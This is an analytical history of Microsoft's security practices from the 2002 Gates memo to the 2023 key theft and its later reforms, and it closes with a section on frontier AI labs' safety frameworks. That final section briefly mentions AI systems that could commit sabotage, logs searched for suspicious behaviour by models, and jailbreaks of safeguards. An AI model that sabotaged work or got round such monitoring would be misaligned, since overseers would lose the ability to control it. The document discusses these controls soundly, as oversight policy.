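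Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Report Malware Prophylaxis* (2011) called the findings slanted because they blamed users. The criticism was reasonable, since Microsoft had designed AutoRun. The company restricted it in Windows 7 and, in February 2011, in XP and Vista, where infection rates then fell. This improvement took little effort, and it came nine years after Gates had asked for products that were secure "right out of the box".

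### How many flaws attackers used

A more direct measure is the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts those that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer and sorts them by when the first known exploit appeared. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists.

| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 |
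| Within 30 days of the patch | 42 | 6 |
| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

The total fell by about 70 per cent, and nearly all of the drop was in flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Zero-days fell much less, so their share of the total rose from about a quarter to about two thirds.

Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported in a February 2019 talk that the company was patching more flaws every year but that attackers exploited fewer of them. BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019) puts the share exploited within 30 days of a patch at 2 to 3 per cent in recent years. This share can fall simply because Microsoft patches more flaws that nobody would have used, so the fall in the number of exploited flaws is better evidence that Windows became harder to attack. The huge releases of 2026 will push the share down further. Security Arsenal counted 964 flaws in that September's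 release, only two of which attackers were known to be using.

Both measures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. This matters more now than in 2001, when worms were easy to notice because they overloaded networks. Cimpanu (2019) reports in *Microsoft* that 90 per cent of the zero-days of 2018 were found in targeted attacks, mostly by government spies, who try to avoid detection.

If exploits became harder to write, their price should have risen. Microsoft wrote that exploits cost more to develop and that undisclosed ones sold for more on the underground market, but it gave no prices. A higher price could also mean that more buyers were competing for the same exploits.

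### Breaking the exploit

Microsoft assumed that some flaws would always remain, so it also tried to make them harder to exploit. The /GS check for buffer overruns was an early example. Microsoft and outside experts give two later defences much of the credit for making attacks harder.

Data Execution Prevention, a feature of Windows XP Service Pack 2, stops a computer from running instructions in memory meant for data. Attackers responded by using instructions already on the computer. They overwrote the stored address to point into Windows itself, and could turn the protection off by linking short pieces of existing code.

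To do this, an attacker has to know where the existing code is. On Windows XP, a given system file was normally at the same address on every computer with the same version, so a worm could have the address built in. *Welcome to BlueHat Shanghai* (Doerr, 2019) dates address space layout randomisation to Vista in 2007. This feature puts the code in a different place each time the computer starts, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program under attack.

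Vista loaded a system file at one of 256 positions in memory, chosen at random. Suppose a worm like Code Red gets one guess at the position on each computer. It succeeds on 1 in 256, so at first it spreads 256 times more slowly, and its doubling time rises from 26 minutes to between four and five days. That would give many administrators time to install a patch. Randomisation gives less protection against an attacker who can keep guessing, or one who has a second flaw that reveals an address, though the latter now needs two flaws instead of one.

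Miller later looked at zero-days that attackers used against Windows between 2015 and 2019. Duo's *Being on the Latest Windows Version Can Thwart Zero Days* reports that only about 40 per cent worked on the newest version. Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version* credits these defences with stopping 66 per cent of incidents. If 40 per cent of the attacks succeeded, that figure must mean 66 per cent of the failures. This is some of the best evidence that Windows itself improved, because the attackers were skilled and used flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Still, some attackers may have targeted only the older version that their victim was using.

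Attackers adapted to each defence. The classic buffer overrun happens on the stack, the memory where a program keeps the address of its next instruction, and /GS protects that address. Among the flaws that Microsoft patched, stack errors fell from 31 in 2006 to 11 in 2019, while errors that corrupt the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, rose from 37 to 130 (Miller, 2020).

Ben Hawkes led Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. He said Miller's account matched the team's experience. But he thought that progress on such defences had stalled, at least in browsers, and that attackers were ahead for now. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that he welcomed Microsoft's admission that these defences alone could not solve the problem.

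### Conficker and WannaCry

In 2019, Miller said that worms such as Nimda and Sasser, the latter from 2004, no longer occurred regularly. There were two large exceptions.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The flaw let an attacker run code on Windows XP machines with file sharing turned on. The first version did not spread far, because hundreds of millions of computers already had the patch. The second, in late December, could also spread by guessing weak passwords and abusing AutoRun. By an estimate that Microsoft quotes, the worm had infected about 7 million computers at its peak, roughly twenty times as many as Code Red.

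Microsoft later analysed three weeks of attempted attacks by Conficker, made more than two years after the patch for the flaw the worm originally exploited. Stolen or guessed passwords were used in 60 per cent of the attempts and the flaw in 20 per cent. Only 6 per cent used AutoRun, but Microsoft had restricted it by then, so it had probably mattered more in 2009. On Windows XP, 43 per cent of the attempts used the flaw. Microsoft saw none that did on Vista, which also had the flaw, and Windows 7 never had it. Better code therefore protected the newer systems from the exploit, but a computer with a weak administrator password was still at risk.

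The WannaCry outbreak in May 2017 was a more serious failure. The worm encrypted victims' files, and the attackers demanded money to restore them. Europol estimated that it had hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 150 countries. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, 59 days before the outbreak.

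Most of the computers WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which had non-executable memory and randomised addresses. A well-funded government agency had found a way past both, and once its exploit leaked, ordinary criminals could use it. But WannaCry's exploit did not work on Windows 10. Similarly, in May 2019 Microsoft patched a dangerous flaw in the Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. The flaw affected Windows XP and Windows 7 but not Windows 8 or Windows 10.

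Windows had two such outbreaks in the thirteen years after Sasser, an improvement on the four in the two years from Code Red to Blaster. But the number of worms is a poor measure of harm, since Conficker probably infected more computers than the earlier four combined.

### Other reasons for the decline

Firewalls could have ended the age of worms even if the code they protected had not improved. A firewall that was on by default would have blocked Blaster on most home computers, and Miller lists it among the defences that made worms rare. It is part of Microsoft's achievement, because turning it on was the original purpose of Service Pack 2, but it doesn't show how well the company's programmers had learned to avoid mistakes.

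Automatic updates also helped. The number of flaws that attackers first exploited more than 30 days after a patch fell from 11 to 1. Microsoft thinks automatic updates explain much of that drop, since an exploit is worth less when most computers already have the patch.

Another possibility is that criminals lost interest in worms. Someone who wants to steal bank passwords or send spam from other people's computers does better if the owners notice nothing, and a fast-spreading worm attracts attention. This may explain much of the decline in large outbreaks, but it doesn't explain why so many zero-days failed on the newest version of Windows, or why XP was infected much more often than Windows 8 when both encountered about as much malware.

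Criminals also turned to other companies' programs. From mid-2010 to mid-2011, between a third and a half of all the exploits Microsoft saw each quarter used flaws in Java, Oracle's software for running programs on many kinds of computer. Among document programs, Adobe's PDF reader was the main target. Ron Gula, who ran the security company Tenable, said that Microsoft's defences had made Windows slower and harder to attack, and that many attackers had moved to web applications, whose developers thought less about security (Rashid, 2012, *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing, Security Still Priority 10 Years Later*).

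Gula's account suggests that Microsoft's work partly caused this shift. Attackers choose the easiest route, so making one harder sends some of them to another. Miller likewise thinks many of them took up phishing (messages that trick people into giving away a password) because it paid better than writing exploits. If so, the drop in exploited flaws is real, but customers' safety improved less than the drop suggests.

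Popularity mattered too, because few criminals write exploits for a system that few people use. eWeek's *Vulnerabilities Fade from the Threat Foreground* reports that only one Microsoft flaw on a list of commonly exploited flaws affected Vista, when Vista was still fairly new. According to Dark Reading's *Windows 7 malware infection rates soar*, infections on Windows 7 rose in 2012 as it aged, though XP's infection rate was still two to three times Vista's.

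### What the critics had asked for

All these measures date from after the change, and Microsoft chose most of them. A week after the Gates memo, the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack published an independent test in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) so that outsiders could judge whether Microsoft was serious.

Their first demand was to separate data from program code, so that opening a document or reading a message would not run anything. Office documents could contain macros (small programs that automate tasks), and Microsoft's e-mail programs could run commands inside a message. The Melissa and Love Bug viruses had spread by abusing these functions. The table lists their main demands and the outcome of each.

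| Demand, January 2002 | Did Microsoft do it? |
|---|---|
| Keep macros out of Office documents | Partly. From Office 2007 the standard file types could not hold macros, but others could. In 2022 Office began to block macros in files from the internet |
| Stop running scripts in e-mail | Yes, in Outlook, by 2007 |
| Remove the ActiveX programs that web pages could run in the browser | Not in Internet Explorer. Its successor, Edge, dropped ActiveX in 2015 |
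| Install only a minimum of functions by default | Largely, on servers, from 2003 |
| Run server programs without an administrator's privileges | Largely, from 2003 |
| Split file sharing from the services bundled with it | No |
| Publish new protocols a year before using them | No, though it published many existing ones in 2008 |
| Abandon the Registry, Windows' central store of settings | No |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Yes, from 2013 |
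| Drop automatic updates until they are secure and reliable | No |

Microsoft made the most progress on defaults and privileges, which it could change without taking much away from customers. It was slowest to change risky features that people depended on. Many companies relied on macros for their daily work, and in 2019, seventeen years after the essay, Miller still named macros as a common way for criminals to trick users. The bundled services also exposed customers to harm, since Conficker and WannaCry both attacked Windows through file sharing.

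Microsoft was right to ignore the critics of automatic updates. They feared that updates would break computers or that attackers would use them to send out malware. Some patches did cause crashes, and in 2012 a spying program called Flame did spread by posing as Windows Update. But Code Red had shown how slowly people install patches when they have to do it themselves. In *25 Years in Application Security*, Shostack (2022), who worked at Microsoft during that period, counts automatic updates as progress, along with randomised memory and better sandboxes, which limit what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

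### The danger of one dominant system

Some critics thought better code could never be enough. In September 2003, a month after Blaster, *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven experts (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a threat. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so nearly all had the same flaws, and an attack that worked on one could spread to the rest. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack on a flaw they share. The experts compared Windows to a farm with a single crop and wanted governments to help "break the monoculture".

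They also blamed Microsoft for making the danger worse by tying its programs closely together. They argued that this had made Windows so complex that fixing one flaw tended to create others, and so hard to leave that customers could not diversify their systems.

An example with invented numbers shows how using a diversity of operating systems can make catastrophe much less likely. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance each year of being hit by a worm that disables every computer running it. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing every computer in a given year. If people divide equally among four systems, and the worms are independent, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent. The average loss is the same in both cases.

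Diversity can be good for society but a bad deal for the companies that would have to buy it. If a company runs all four systems, the chance that a worm hits at least one of them is 34 per cent, and a thief who gets into any of them may be able to steal what he wants. The company also has to pay people who understand each system.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had an interest in its conclusions, because its members included Oracle and Sun and it had taken part in antitrust cases against Microsoft. The experts said this had not influenced them. *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (Ward, 2003) reports that one of them, Perry Metzger, said the problem would be the same if every machine ran Apple's system, and that Schneier "wouldn't put any of the blame on Microsoft". According to EDRi, Geer lost his job at the security company @stake,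 which said he had published the report without its approval. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed about the danger but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". It offered few remedies, and Schneier conceded that the group spoke as scientists, not as experts on policy.

Three years later Windows still had about 97 per cent of the market. Andre Gold, who ran information security at Continental Airlines, had considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted the airline's operations, but decided that specialist staff for each system would cost too much. Pescatore of Gartner, who had told companies in 2001 to look for alternatives to IIS, now advised them to standardise. Both spoke to eWeek for *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

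Microsoft's most useful answer was to randomise memory, which makes each copy of Windows slightly different, so an exploit that works on one computer may fail on the next. Geer called this "total vindication". Randomisation gives some of the protection of diversity with almost no burden on customers, but only against exploits that depend on knowing a memory address. It does not protect against mistakes in the design of Windows or weak passwords.

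### Memory errors and missing patches

Mistakes in handling memory, such as buffer overruns, were still the main source of flaws, accounting for about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched each year from 2006 to 2019. Miller reports that the share was also high in other companies' software: similar for Apple's systems, about 60 per cent of serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser, and about 90 per cent for Android.

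The cause is largely the choice of programming language. C and C++ rely on programmers to keep track of memory, and even trained programmers make mistakes. Miller gives the example of a flaw he introduced into the core of Windows in 2016, which an outside researcher found three years later. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically, and by 2019 Microsoft wanted its developers to move to them. But replacing tens of millions of lines of old code is slow, and Shostack expects most systems to have cores written in C for another 25 years.

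Patches protect only the people who install them. BornCity concluded from Miller's figures that administrators could wait up to 30 days without much extra risk, which would also help them avoid faulty patches. Installing the patch within 30 days would have been soon enough for WannaCry, but waiting that long is risky in general. Google Cloud studied exploited flaws in many companies' products and found that attackers first used 42 per cent of them after the patch was out, often within hours or days.

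## Did the change last?

Only part of the change lasted. Microsoft kept the SDL and went on making Windows harder to attack, but by 2017 some of its product teams were again putting sales ahead of security. In 2023 Chinese spies used a stolen Microsoft key to read the e-mail of senior American officials, and a government review concluded the next year that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft responded with a much larger programme than the one in 2002. It has finished much of the work, but there is little public evidence so far that it suffers fewer breaches.

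### The end of the Trustworthy Computing group

A central group had run Trustworthy Computing since the Gates memo. Microsoft broke up the group in September 2014, the same week it laid off 2,100 people. According to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pulls Plug on Trustworthy Computing Group* (2014), members who kept their jobs were to join the Cloud and Enterprise division or the legal department.

Scott Charney, who led the group, said he had designed the change himself and denied that the company was losing interest in security. In Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014), he argued that processes made for "boxed products on a three-year ship cycle" were no longer enough, because Microsoft now changed its online services constantly and foreign governments were attacking them. His team would still run the SDL for the whole company, but from inside Cloud and Enterprise, where he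 expected it to make decisions faster and have more influence on engineers. An expert quoted in eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* agreed. He thought security staff who belonged to the business from the start would cause less frustration than outsiders who asked for changes later.

The drawback was that the people who ran the SDL now worked for the division with the most to gain from releasing cloud services quickly. Satya Nadella had become chief executive earlier that year and staked the company's future on Azure, its cloud business, which was far behind Amazon's.

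### What the cloud changed

A cloud service runs on the provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. This removes the problem that let Code Red and WannaCry spread, because Microsoft can patch its own machines without waiting for millions of customers to do it. But a single mistake by Microsoft can now expose all those customers at once.

The SDL dealt mainly with mistakes engineers make before release. The safety of a cloud service also depends on what staff do every day afterwards, such as how they store secret keys, which old accounts they leave open and what records they keep. Charney's team had a separate programme for this, Operational Security Assurance. Attackers are also less reliant on flaws in code if they can log in as somebody else. Microsoft (2025) estimates that around 80 per cent of security incidents start with phishing or a stolen identity.

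Cloud flaws can also be missing from the public record. Providers do not always request a CVE number for a flaw they can fix without customers having to act, so a cloud service may have few CVEs and still be in serious danger.

### An engineer's warnings

The best account of how Microsoft weighed security against growth in these years is a 2024 story by the investigative news organisation ProPublica about Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer. Harris had worked on a team that helped important customers after break-ins. While investigating one break-in in 2016, he began to study Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a program that many organisations ran on their own servers so that employees could log in once and use all their cloud services.

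When an employee logs in, AD FS issues a token, which is a digital pass that identifies the person, and signs it with a secret key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the person in. Harris realised that an attacker who broke into the server could copy the key and forge tokens for anybody in the organisation, including its most powerful administrators. The forged logins would look normal, so the victim would be unlikely to notice them.

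Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which declined to act. Its staff argued that the attacker would first have to break into the customer's server, and that this was the "security boundary" that mattered. The term had no formal definition at the time.

He then suggested to the team that managed sign-in products that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single login until it had a permanent solution. By his account, everyone agreed that the problem was serious, but nobody wanted to move quickly. A product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers. It would also annoy the federal government, whose employees needed the single login to reach the cloud with their compulsory smart cards. Microsoft was then hoping to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. The single login also gave Microsoft an advantage over its rival Okta, whose customers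 had to log in twice. Harris recalled the manager telling him that this was "a business decision, not a technical one".

The security company CyberArk published the same attack method in 2017, and researchers from another company, Mandiant, released tools for it in 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from the company SolarWinds and had spied on many organisations, including US government agencies, among them the one that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The hackers also forged tokens in the way Harris had described. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

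Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. This has some support, since CyberArk recalls that researchers from other companies were also dismissive when it described the attack to them. Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's president, told the Senate in 2021 that the hackers had forged tokens in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft knew about. Harris now works for a competitor, and the managers' words come from his memory. But three former colleagues remember him complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the force.

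Other former employees described a wider problem. In 2001 the Response Center's staff had complained about other teams' excuses for not fixing flaws, but by 2017 its own staff were making similar excuses. The Center received hundreds or thousands of reports a month and had too few people to handle them. Dustin Childs, a former employee of the Center, told ProPublica that staff learned to look for reasons to mark a case "won't fix". Nate Warfield, who joined in 2016, called Azure "the Wild West" and said its engineers were promoted for releasing new features, never for fixing security bugs.

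### How hackers used a stolen key

In 2023 a different group of hackers, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, forged tokens with one of Microsoft's own keys. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major breaches for the US government.

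Microsoft had one sign-in system for consumers and another for organisations, and each signed tokens with its own keys. Providers replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for organisations but still did it by hand, and rarely, for consumers. In 2021, after a large outage that it linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm for old keys. As a result, a key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023.

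Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 obtained this key. It examined 46 theories and suspects a connection with an earlier break-in. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave one of its engineers a Microsoft login, unaware that Storm-0558 already controlled the engineer's computer. The hackers used the login to enter Microsoft's network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems, but Microsoft has found no evidence that they took the key then.

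The key should only have worked for consumer accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created one place where programs could look up the valid keys for both consumer and organisational accounts. It did not properly update the code that programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including Exchange Online, its cloud e-mail service for organisations, no longer distinguished between the two kinds of key. The hackers could therefore use the consumer key to open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

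From May 2023 the hackers read e-mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state was due to visit Beijing. Microsoft thinks the hackers kept the number of victims small to avoid discovery.

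The State Department discovered the breach in mid-June. Its security staff had written their own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which went off when a program opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The alarm needed a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and took ten days to establish that they were forging tokens. The Commerce Department could not find out everything the hackers had done, because it had not bought the licence and so Microsoft had not collected the records.

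The Board identified several measures that would have prevented the breach or limited the damage.

| What helped the hackers | What could have stopped or limited them |
|---|---|
| A key from 2016 still worked | Automatic replacement, or an alarm for old keys |
| One key covered all consumer accounts | Separate keys for each customer |
| Work e-mail accepted consumer keys | A check on which system the key belonged to |
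| Microsoft accepted tokens that it had never issued | A database of every token issued |
| Most victims had no detailed log | Detailed logs for all customers at no extra charge |

Twenty years earlier, several independent defences in Windows Server 2003 had protected its users from a serious flaw. The sign-in system had too few such defences, so one stolen key and one mistake in checking it were enough to expose nearly everyone.

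### The Review Board's verdict

The Board published its findings in April 2024. It called the breach "preventable" and concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It blamed a series of company decisions, such as the one to stop replacing keys without first building a system to replace them automatically.

The Board's best evidence came from comparing Microsoft with other cloud providers. Google's analysts had linked Storm-0558 to the hackers who broke into Google and many other companies in 2009. After that breach, Google redesigned its sign-in system to record as many of the tokens it issued as possible, so that it could recognise forgeries. Amazon gave each user separate keys, and Oracle gave each customer its own. Each of the main measures the Board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers, so Microsoft could hardly argue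 that they were impractical. But the Board learned about these companies largely from their own briefings, and it did not investigate a breach at any of them as closely as it did Microsoft's.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also criticised Microsoft's honesty with customers. In September 2023 the company said that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence that any such file contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft knew how the theft had happened and had fixed the problem.

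The Board quoted the passage of the memo in which Gates told staff to choose security over features, and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It also advised the company to consider giving new features lower priority across its cloud services and other products until it had made substantial security improvements. That would have been a broader version of the 2002 halt. In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate e-mail. It later found that the hackers had also accessed some of its source code.

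### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started its new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. A month after the Board's verdict, Nadella extended it to the whole company in *Prioritizing security above all else*. He told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority. In some cases, he wrote, this would mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems, but he did not announce a general halt to development.

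The instruction closely resembles the one Gates gave in 2002, but Nadella tied it to pay. Part of senior leaders' compensation would depend on progress with security, and Microsoft would consider security when it hired and rewarded other staff. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual performance portion of each top executive's bonus. Since August 2024, every employee has also had a security goal to discuss in performance reviews. This addresses Warfield's complaint about promotions, at least on paper. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received about $5 million, half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79 million, mostly because of shares. A top executive's income therefore still depended far more on the company's growth than on its security.

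Microsoft also created a Cybersecurity Governance Council in 2024 and appointed deputy chief information security officers, who work with the heads of its product groups. Microsoft describes their job as overseeing risk and creating accountability. Harris had complained that an engineer had nowhere to go after everybody rejected their warning, and a deputy could be someone to go to. It is less clear whether a deputy can stop a release, as an SDL adviser could.

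By April 2025 the programme had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is about 22 times the labour that 8,500 people could supply in the two-month Windows push. But the 34,000 figure is Microsoft's own and probably includes work its security staff would have done anyway.

### Finished tasks and fewer breaches

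Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. These total 18 objectives, whereas the April 2025 report covered 28. Microsoft may have combined some objectives, or the other ten may have made less progress.

The more detailed figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) mostly measure how much work the company has done:

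| Area | Reported result, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing | 99.97 per cent of combinations of user and device |
| Computing resources closed to public access | More than 732,000 |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| New ways of detecting attacks | More than 100 in a year |
| Employees who completed compulsory training | More than 99 per cent |

Some of this work would make a repeat of the 2023 breach harder. For example, Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it kept its signing keys in special hardware and replaced them automatically. Removing unused applications also gives attackers fewer ways in.

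Even high coverage can leave an attacker a way in. If a company had 500,000 combinations of user and device, 99.97 per cent coverage would leave 150 unprotected. Storm-0558 needed only one engineer's computer to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. The figures for culture also have limits. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024, but employees whose reviews now include security have a reason to give the answer management wants.

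*Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) reports that Microsoft's leaders believe the programme is producing results. Better evidence would be the number of serious break-ins each year, how long the intruders stayed, and whether Microsoft or a customer noticed first. Even a few years without a serious break-in would prove little, because such break-ins are rare. If a company suffers one every two years on average, and they occur independently, it has a 37 per cent chance of going two years without one even if its security has not improved.

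### SharePoint and Senator Wyden

In July 2025, more than a year after Nadella's instruction, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. They attacked copies on customers' own servers and did not affect the cloud version. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. These were incomplete and attackers found ways around them, so Microsoft began releasing emergency patches on 20 July. The attackers also stole secret keys from the servers, so they could get back in even after an owner installed the new patch, unless the owner also replaced the keys.

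Eye Security, the Dutch company that raised the alarm, counted more than 400 affected systems. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The American nuclear weapons agency was again among the victims. The failed patches suggest a weakness in the last stage of the SDL, the search for root causes, which Microsoft had practised for two decades. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not investigate, because the US government had dismissed all its members in January.

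That September, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". His main example was a 2024 attack on Ascension, an American hospital chain, in which criminals stole the data of 5.6 million people. Wyden said they gained control of the network partly because Windows by default still accepted RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s with well-known weaknesses. He compared Microsoft, which also sells security products, to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic, that removing it at once would break customers' systems, and that it would start disabling RC4 by default in 2026. In 2002, Microsoft had given the same reason for keeping risky old features, but it had at least turned many of them off.

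The same concern about selling security returned in February 2026, when Nadella (2026) announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Hayete Gallot would replace Charlie Bell as head of security. Gallot came from Google's cloud business, where she had run customer experience. Nadella said that he and Bell had long planned the change because Bell wanted to return to engineering. Risky Business' *Microsoft's Forgoes Its Secure Future* interpreted the change as a sign that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure.

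In July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that Gallot's reorganisation had led to several hundred layoffs and a shift towards AI security tools. Microsoft declined to comment. The cuts were in the business that sells security products, so they do not show that Microsoft now protects its own systems less. The company's AI tools found many of the flaws fixed in the record patches of 2026, and the fixes also helped customers who had not bought any security product.

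### Why security lost its priority

One possible cause is that the threat became less visible. Large worms became rare after 2004, which removed much of the public embarrassment that had pushed Microsoft to change. Charney recalled that the work in 2002 had been about "stopping the bleeding". The danger remained, as the 2009 attack on Google showed, but spies try to leave no trace. A stolen mailbox puts less pressure on a company than a worm that shuts down cash machines, especially if nobody discovers the theft.

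The most direct evidence points to growth incentives. Former employees told ProPublica that people were promoted for building features, that Azure's teams were under pressure to catch up with Amazon, and that the Pentagon contract was a reason not to warn customers. This is what Anderson's theory predicts for a company competing for a new market. Gates had argued in 2002 that customers would not enter Microsoft's next market until they trusted it, but they bought its cloud services anyway. Microsoft won part of the Pentagon contract after the SolarWinds attack, and its share price more than doubled in the following three and a half years. Microsoft reported that Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, a rise of 41 per cent. However, most of the testimony concerns a few teams. Microsoft also stopped replacing keys after an outage, which suggests that it was more worried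 about reliability than new features.

Security staff had also lost independence. By the time of Harris's warnings, the Response Center reported to the executive in charge of Azure's cloud security. But Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group in the same year that Nadella took over and made the cloud his priority, so the timing can't separate the two causes. The SDL also remained in force. Senior executives had always been able to overrule its advisers, so even a strong central group might have lost the argument over AD FS.

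The move to the cloud explains how the 2023 breach happened better than it explains why security lacked priority. Reviewing code before release would not have replaced an old key or found the hackers on an engineer's computer. Good threat modeling, however, should have led Microsoft to ask which keys the e-mail service would accept. The SharePoint flaws and RC4 were in traditional products, the kind Microsoft had designed the SDL for.

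Amazon, Google and Oracle also sold cloud services and wanted to grow, yet the Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had protections that Microsoft lacked. Growth and the cloud therefore do not fully explain why Microsoft did worse. Its consumer sign-in system was probably part of the reason, because it was more than 20 years old and Microsoft had put off modernising it. Experience may also have contributed. Google was itself hacked in 2009 and rebuilt its sign-in system afterwards, much as Microsoft had reworked Windows after Code Red.

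## How do AI labs now decide between safety and new capabilities?

Senior executives at a frontier lab decide, under a safety framework that the company wrote and can rewrite. The framework is a published policy on which model abilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. It goes further than the Gates memo of 2002, which set a priority but no thresholds or procedure. But the labs' promises to stop training or release now depend more on what their rivals do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic also discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some users for eleven months.

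### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly commit sabotage. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

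The safeguards for the first threshold are fairly specific. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its plans for the fourth threshold are less definite, and include ambitious research projects on security and a complete log of critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

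The fourth threshold is the hardest to measure. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if training compute and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The doubling counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

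OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, calls the structure more sensible than the old one's but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

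Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, works in much the same way. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and tests its models regularly to get some warning before they reach one. Under the 2025 version, if a model has reached one of these levels, Google releases it only after an internal body accepts a written argument that the risk is tolerable.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published less. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on safety tests, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised, and published one the following month. It also does not appear among the participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, and the report describes a pilot in which it assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside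 their own companies.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who is also a co-founder, decide between safety and new capabilities. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the two men judge whether it is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

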